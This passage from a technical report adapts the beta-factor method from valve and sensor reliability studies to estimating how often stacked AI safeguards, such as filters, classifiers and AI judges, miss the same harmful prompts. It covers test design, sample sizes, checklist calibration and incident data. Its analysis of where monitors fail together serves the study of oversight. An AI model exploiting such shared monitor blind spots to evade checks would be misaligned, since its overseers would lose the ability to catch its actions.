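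A second estimate treats every shared event as exactly two failures. It gives 24 ÷ (211 + 24), or 10%, which may be too low because it ignores the size of the larger events. A third takes account of both the number of failures and the size of the group:

β = sum of Y(Y − 1) ÷ ((n − 1) × sum of Y)

Y is the number of components that failed in an event (1 for an isolated failure), and n is the number of components in the group. Hauge and colleagues work through an example with level transmitters, which measure how full a tank is. The data include 41 isolated failures and three shared events, in which 9, 2 and 2 transmitters failed. The formula gives (72 + 2 + 2) ÷ (8 × 54), or 17.6%.

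The weak point in the estimate is the group size, n. The records did not show which transmitters backed each other up, so the researchers assumed that every group had nine transmitters, the number that failed in the largest event. With groups of 18, the same failures would give a β of 8.3%.

For shutdown valves, the third method gives 16%. Hauge and colleagues gave this method the most weight but also used their judgement, and their 12% lies between the second and third estimates. They made a much larger adjustment for fire dampers. The three estimates were 52%, 36% and 37%, which they considered so high that they suggested 20% instead.

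| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | In shared events | Suggested β | β in the 2013 handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

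Every suggested value is more than double the earlier one and above 10%, the highest value the IEC checklist can give for sensors and final elements. Engineers who relied on the older figures probably overestimated how much their backups helped.

The study left out logic units, which are the computers that decide when to act and the closest equivalent to an AI classifier. There were few recorded failures, and the sites had no labelling system that would let the reviewers trace them.

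### Adjusting the average for one site

The averages hide large differences between sites. For shutdown valves, β ranged from 5% at one installation to 40% at another. Hauge and colleagues therefore wrote checklists for different types of equipment, to adjust the average β for a particular site.

In the checklist for shutdown valves, design questions carry 45% of the weight, operation and maintenance 35%, and the environment 20%. These shares follow the causes of the failures the reviewers found. For each question, the assessor multiplies the weight by 3 if the site has no defence, by 1 if its defence is ordinary, by 0.5 if it is better than usual, and by 0.1 if there is documented proof that it works very well. The assessor then adds the results to get the adjustment.

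In the study's example the adjustment is 0.79, so β is 12% × 0.79, or 9.5%. If every question applied, β would be 36% for a site with no defences and 1.2% for a site with the best rating on each one.

In this method, the averages and category weights come from observed failures, but the multipliers are judgements. Hauge and colleagues also point out that a single site has too few failures to confirm its own β.

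### What an AI developer would have to record

AI developers have two advantages over the valve researchers. They know which layers back each other up, so they don't have to guess the size of a group, and they can produce failures whenever they like by attacking their own systems. However, a prompt that the first AI layer blocks normally never reaches the second, so the record doesn't show whether the second would have blocked it too. Valve researchers don't have this problem, because testing one valve doesn't stop anyone from testing the next.

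Ordinary operating logs are a poor source of calibration data when the second layer sees only the prompts that the first one passes. Suppose 10,000 harmful prompts arrive, the first layer passes 100 of them and the second passes 20 of those. The joint miss rate is 0.2%, but the developer can't tell from the logs whether the layers fail independently. The second layer may be weak and miss 20% of all harmful prompts, regardless of what the first one misses. It may also miss only 1% overall, in which case its misses overlap heavily with those of the first layer. To find out, the developer has to run both layers on all 10,000 prompts and record what each would have decided. Someone also has to look for the 20 prompts that got through, since neither layer flagged them.

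Outside testers may need access with one layer switched off. In April 2026, for example, SecureBio, which evaluates AI models' knowledge of biology and biosecurity, tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the biological content filter disabled. Tests like this can show which prompts the model itself refuses. Running the same prompts through the filter afterwards would show how often both layers miss the same ones.

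Separate verdicts are not enough if one layer changes what another reads, as in the jailbreak study. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that reordering the same components creates a different system. The developer therefore has to attack the stack exactly as it will be deployed.

The same attacks must also run against the model with no added safeguards, because filters that never block anything otherwise look perfectly correlated. Each attack needs several runs. After two runs on Llama-2, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that no pair of safeguards was more correlated than the attack's own repeat runs, but a third run overturned that result. The runs must also use separate random numbers. They did not in an earlier version of the study, so the attack could repeat the same search against two inactive safeguards and make them appear to fail together.

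Every case also needs a difficulty score, so that misses on hard prompts are not attributed to a shared vendor or shared training data. Alotaibi and Ahmed took their scores from the unprotected model, while Yang used the share of layers outside the pair that missed the case. The two approaches can give different answers, so a developer should choose one before seeing the results.

Grading errors matter more as misses become rarer. If the true joint miss rate is 0.1% and the grader wrongly labels 1% of safe responses as harmful, about ten of every eleven recorded joint misses will be false. People should therefore check every recorded joint miss.

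Graders can also undercount real misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader declined to score 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly from attacks that had worked, and a second grader judged 167 of them harmful. Counting the unscored responses as safe would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards. Ghanem notes that AI judges are biased towards models that resemble them, which is a reason to choose a grader from a different model family than the layers it scores.

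Developers should log the exact model behind every verdict. When Yang requested a DeepSeek model under the name deepseek-chat, a model called deepseek-v4-flash answered all 1,638 calls. The GPT-5.5 verdicts in the same study have no recorded version or date, so nobody can reproduce them. Developers should also keep each layer's original verdict, including referrals to a person, so others can score referrals differently.

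### How many harmful cases a test needs

A test of a good stack may find no joint misses at all, which does not mean that the joint miss rate is zero. If the true rate is P, the chance of seeing no joint misses in n independent cases is (1 − P)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for P gives the 95% upper bound:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 560 cases, the number of dangerous actions in Yang's study, the bound would be 0.54%. If two layers each missed 1% of cases, β could still be as high as 53%.

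A claim that β is 10% or less requires the bound to be no higher than the joint miss rate at a β of 10%. When each layer misses 1% of harmful cases, that rate is 0.108% under the two-layer formula. The developer therefore needs to test about 2,800 harmful cases (3 ÷ 0.00108) with no joint misses. The table also shows how likely fully independent layers would be to pass such a test.

| Each layer's miss rate | Claim to support | Joint miss rate at that β | Harmful cases needed | Chance that independent layers pass |
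|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | β of 10% or less | 0.108% | 2,800 | 76% |
| 1% | β of 1% or less | 0.020% | 15,000 | 22% |
| 0.1% | β of 10% or less | 0.010% | 30,000 | 97% |
| 0.1% | β of 1% or less | 0.0011% | 270,000 | 76% |

Independent layers can fail because both may miss the same case by chance. One joint miss raises the upper bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the developer in the first row would then need about 4,400 cases.

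These numbers depend mostly on how many misses the test produces. Each layer misses about 28 cases in the first row and about 30 in the third. If β were 10%, the chance that none of roughly 30 misses were shared would be about 5%. A developer can therefore save money by running a cheap layer on every case and an expensive one, such as a human reviewer, only on the cases the cheap one misses. The developer would also need to run the expensive layer on a random sample of the other cases to measure its overall miss rate. Stronger attacks also produce more misses per case, but the result then applies specifically to those attacks.

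The miss rates themselves are uncertain. A layer that misses 28 of 2,800 cases could have a true miss rate from about 0.7% to 1.4%. If the true rate were 0.7% for both layers, finding no joint misses would support only an upper bound on β of about 15%.

The calculation also assumes the cases are unrelated. A set of 2,800 prompts might consist of 28 rewordings of each of 100 requests. If results for rewordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the formula Kohli used for effective votes reduces the 2,800 prompts to about 190 independent cases.

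Developers could reduce the burden by combining new results with an earlier estimate. For valves, Hauge and colleagues suggest that ten years without a common-cause failure would be a reason to lower an assumed β of 10%, though not to zero. Suppose an AI developer starts with an estimate of 10% and gives it the same weight as 20 earlier misses, two of them shared. After 30 more misses with none shared, the estimate becomes 2 ÷ 50, or 4%. The result depends on the weight given to the initial figure, and that weight is again a judgement unless it comes from other stacks.

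### From measured stacks to checklist weights

A successful test of this kind gives β for one pair of layers. A checklist has to predict β for untested pairs, so calibrating it requires testing many more stacks.

A checklist with eight categories has at least eight weights to fit. Measuring β for one stack gives only the correct total, which countless sets of weights could produce. Eight suitably different stacks could determine the weights if every measured β were exact, but every measurement has a margin of error, so more are needed. A common rule of thumb in statistics is at least ten observations for each fitted weight, which would mean at least 80 stacks.

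Counting every pair of layers as a separate observation would exaggerate the amount of data. Twenty layers form 190 pairs, but each layer appears in 19 of them, so one unusual layer affects all 19. A pair with no joint misses provides only an upper limit on β, so entering it as zero would make the checklist underestimate dependence.

The stacks have to differ in ways that let analysts separate the effect of each factor on the checklist. If every rule filter in the data came from one supplier and every AI judge from another, analysts couldn't separate the effect of mechanism from the effect of supplier. Alotaibi and Ahmed faced a similar problem because all seven of their safeguards protected the same model. They write that testing whether the shared model causes shared failures would require changing the model while keeping the safeguards fixed.

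A developer could build eight versions of a second classifier, one for each combination of sharing or not sharing the first classifier's base model, training data and definition of harm. Comparing each version's misses with the first classifier's would show how much sharing each factor contributes to joint misses, at least for classifiers of that kind.

The SINTEF researchers needed only six sites because they set the category weights from the causes of the failures they found. An AI developer could likewise investigate each joint miss and give more weight to the most common causes. However, a common cause may be hard to prevent, so the developer could not tell from its frequency how much a particular defence would lower β. It is also harder to find out why a neural network passed a prompt than why a valve stuck. Even among the valves, detectors and transmitters, the reviewers generally did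 not see identical shared events at more than one site, so one AI company's list of causes might be of limited use to another.

After choosing the weights, the developer has to test the checklist on stacks that weren't used to choose them. With eight weights and eight stacks, some set of weights will usually reproduce every β, even if the questions are unrelated to joint failures.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, proposes a similar precaution for comparing the safety of AI models. Researchers would explore 40% of the test cases and keep the other 60% locked until they had settled on the models, exclusions, scoring rules and analysis code. For a checklist, the locked portion should contain whole stacks that share no layers with the other portion. Otherwise the weights could reflect quirks of particular layers. Assessors should complete the checklist for each locked stack before anyone measures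 its β, and at least two should score it separately to see whether they agree.

The checklist should also have to predict β better than a simple rule. One such rule, based on Yang's results, predicts a β of about 0.45 for any two AI judges and zero for a rule filter paired with a judge. If the checklist's eight categories cannot predict β for new stacks more accurately than that, most of its questions are unnecessary.

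Some of the locked stacks should contain newer models than the ones used for fitting. If safeguards follow the trend that Goel and colleagues found, weights fitted to one generation of models would underestimate β for the next.

### A limit that extra layers cannot lower

Some safety arguments already need the number that a calibrated checklist would provide. For example, SAGE, Eslamimehr's proposed system for controlling the release and operation of high-risk generative AI, includes a bound on how often several detectors all miss the same catastrophic event.

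Let γ be the probability of a shared problem that could defeat every detector at once, such as a gap in a policy that they all apply. If the detectors miss independently whenever this problem is absent, then

joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × product of the detectors' miss rates

The miss rates on the right are the rates when the shared problem is absent. If γ is 0.1% and each detector's miss rate is 1%, two detectors have a joint miss rate of at most 0.11%, and three have at most 0.1001%. Adding or improving detectors brings the bound closer to 0.1% but never below it, so a developer who must certify a joint miss rate of 0.05% has to reduce γ.

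In the beta-factor model, γ is β times a layer's miss rate. A β of 10% and a miss rate of 1% give the 0.1% in the example.

The actual joint miss rate may be lower than γ, because the bound assumes that the shared problem always defeats every detector. However, the developer cannot prove a lower rate from these assumptions.

Shared difficulty can violate the independence condition. In the background section's easy-and-hard example, setting γ to zero would give an upper bound of 1%, below the true joint miss rate of 1.81%. The developer could make the bound valid by treating a hard case as the shared problem, but γ would then be 50% and the bound would be too high to be useful.

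Eslamimehr gives no value for γ and treats it as something to measure. Developers would estimate it from staged attacks and from exercises that test detectors as conditions change, then include the evidence in the signed document that authorises a release. The paper's experiment cannot provide the estimate because it tested ten models separately, without a stack of detectors.

The sample-size problem described above also applies to very low targets. Showing by direct testing that the joint miss rate is below one in a million would take about three million cases without a joint miss.

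### Where the data could come from

AI companies publish some results for individual safeguards in system cards, which describe a model's safety tests. OpenAI's 2025 card for ChatGPT agent reported that training prevented bad outputs for 88% of inputs on one test set and 97% on another. A monitor scored 84% on a third set. Because the sets were different, readers cannot work out from these figures how many inputs would get past both layers. Even if the monitor also caught 84% of the first set, the share of that set that got past both layers could be anything from zero to 12%.

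The 2026 cards give reasons for caution about reusing such figures. OpenAI (2026) states in the GPT-5.5 card that its results come from offline evaluations except where noted, so they may not reflect what attackers do to the live system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards adapted to each of three models, so a β for one might not apply to the others. A later addition to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

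None of these statements gives a joint miss rate. Yang looked for earlier measurements of correlated failure within a stack of AI safeguards and found only the jailbreak study by Alotaibi, Ahmed and their colleagues. Companies therefore do not seem to have published joint misses in a form that researchers could easily find and use.

Incidents could also provide calibration data. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, OpenAI ran retrospective tests and concluded that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. That conclusion covers the safeguards as a group, but calibration would require OpenAI to publish each layer's decisions on the same actions.

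New laws will produce more incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027. Neither law requires reports to include every safeguard's verdict, so a report might describe a joint miss without identifying which safeguards failed.

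Even detailed reports of this kind would not be enough to estimate β, because they cover only serious incidents. If one layer misses a harmful request and the next one blocks it, there is normally nothing to report. Hauge and colleagues could estimate β for shutdown valves only because they counted the 211 isolated failures as well as the 68 shared ones.

The nuclear industry has a better model for sharing data. The International Common Cause Data Exchange (ICDE) began in 1994, and the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, has run it since 1998. According to Hauge and colleagues, it collected events from nine countries and gave advice on how to classify root causes, coupling factors and the ways staff discover failures. It exists to record joint failures and, among other aims, to estimate the parameters of common-cause models. But its records cover nuclear plant equipment, such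 as valves and level sensors, and not AI safeguards.

For AI safeguards, the best public records of joint misses come from research. Yang has released every layer's verdict on each action, so anyone can count the misses for any combination of layers. Two of the 560 dangerous actions got past all five layers, which gives a wide 95% interval for the full stack's miss rate, from about 0.04% to 1.3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed have also released data from their experiments. The two studies cover only a few related stacks, far too few to fit eight weights.

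An AI version of the ICDE would have to collect each layer's verdict and model version, the type of attack, and the number of cases that every layer caught. Companies may be reluctant to share prompts that defeat their safeguards. Eslamimehr handled a similar problem by restricting access to harmful prompts and publishing each one's digital fingerprint and risk category. Two companies could compare fingerprints to learn whether the same prompt had defeated both their stacks, but changing a single character would change the fingerprint and hide the match.
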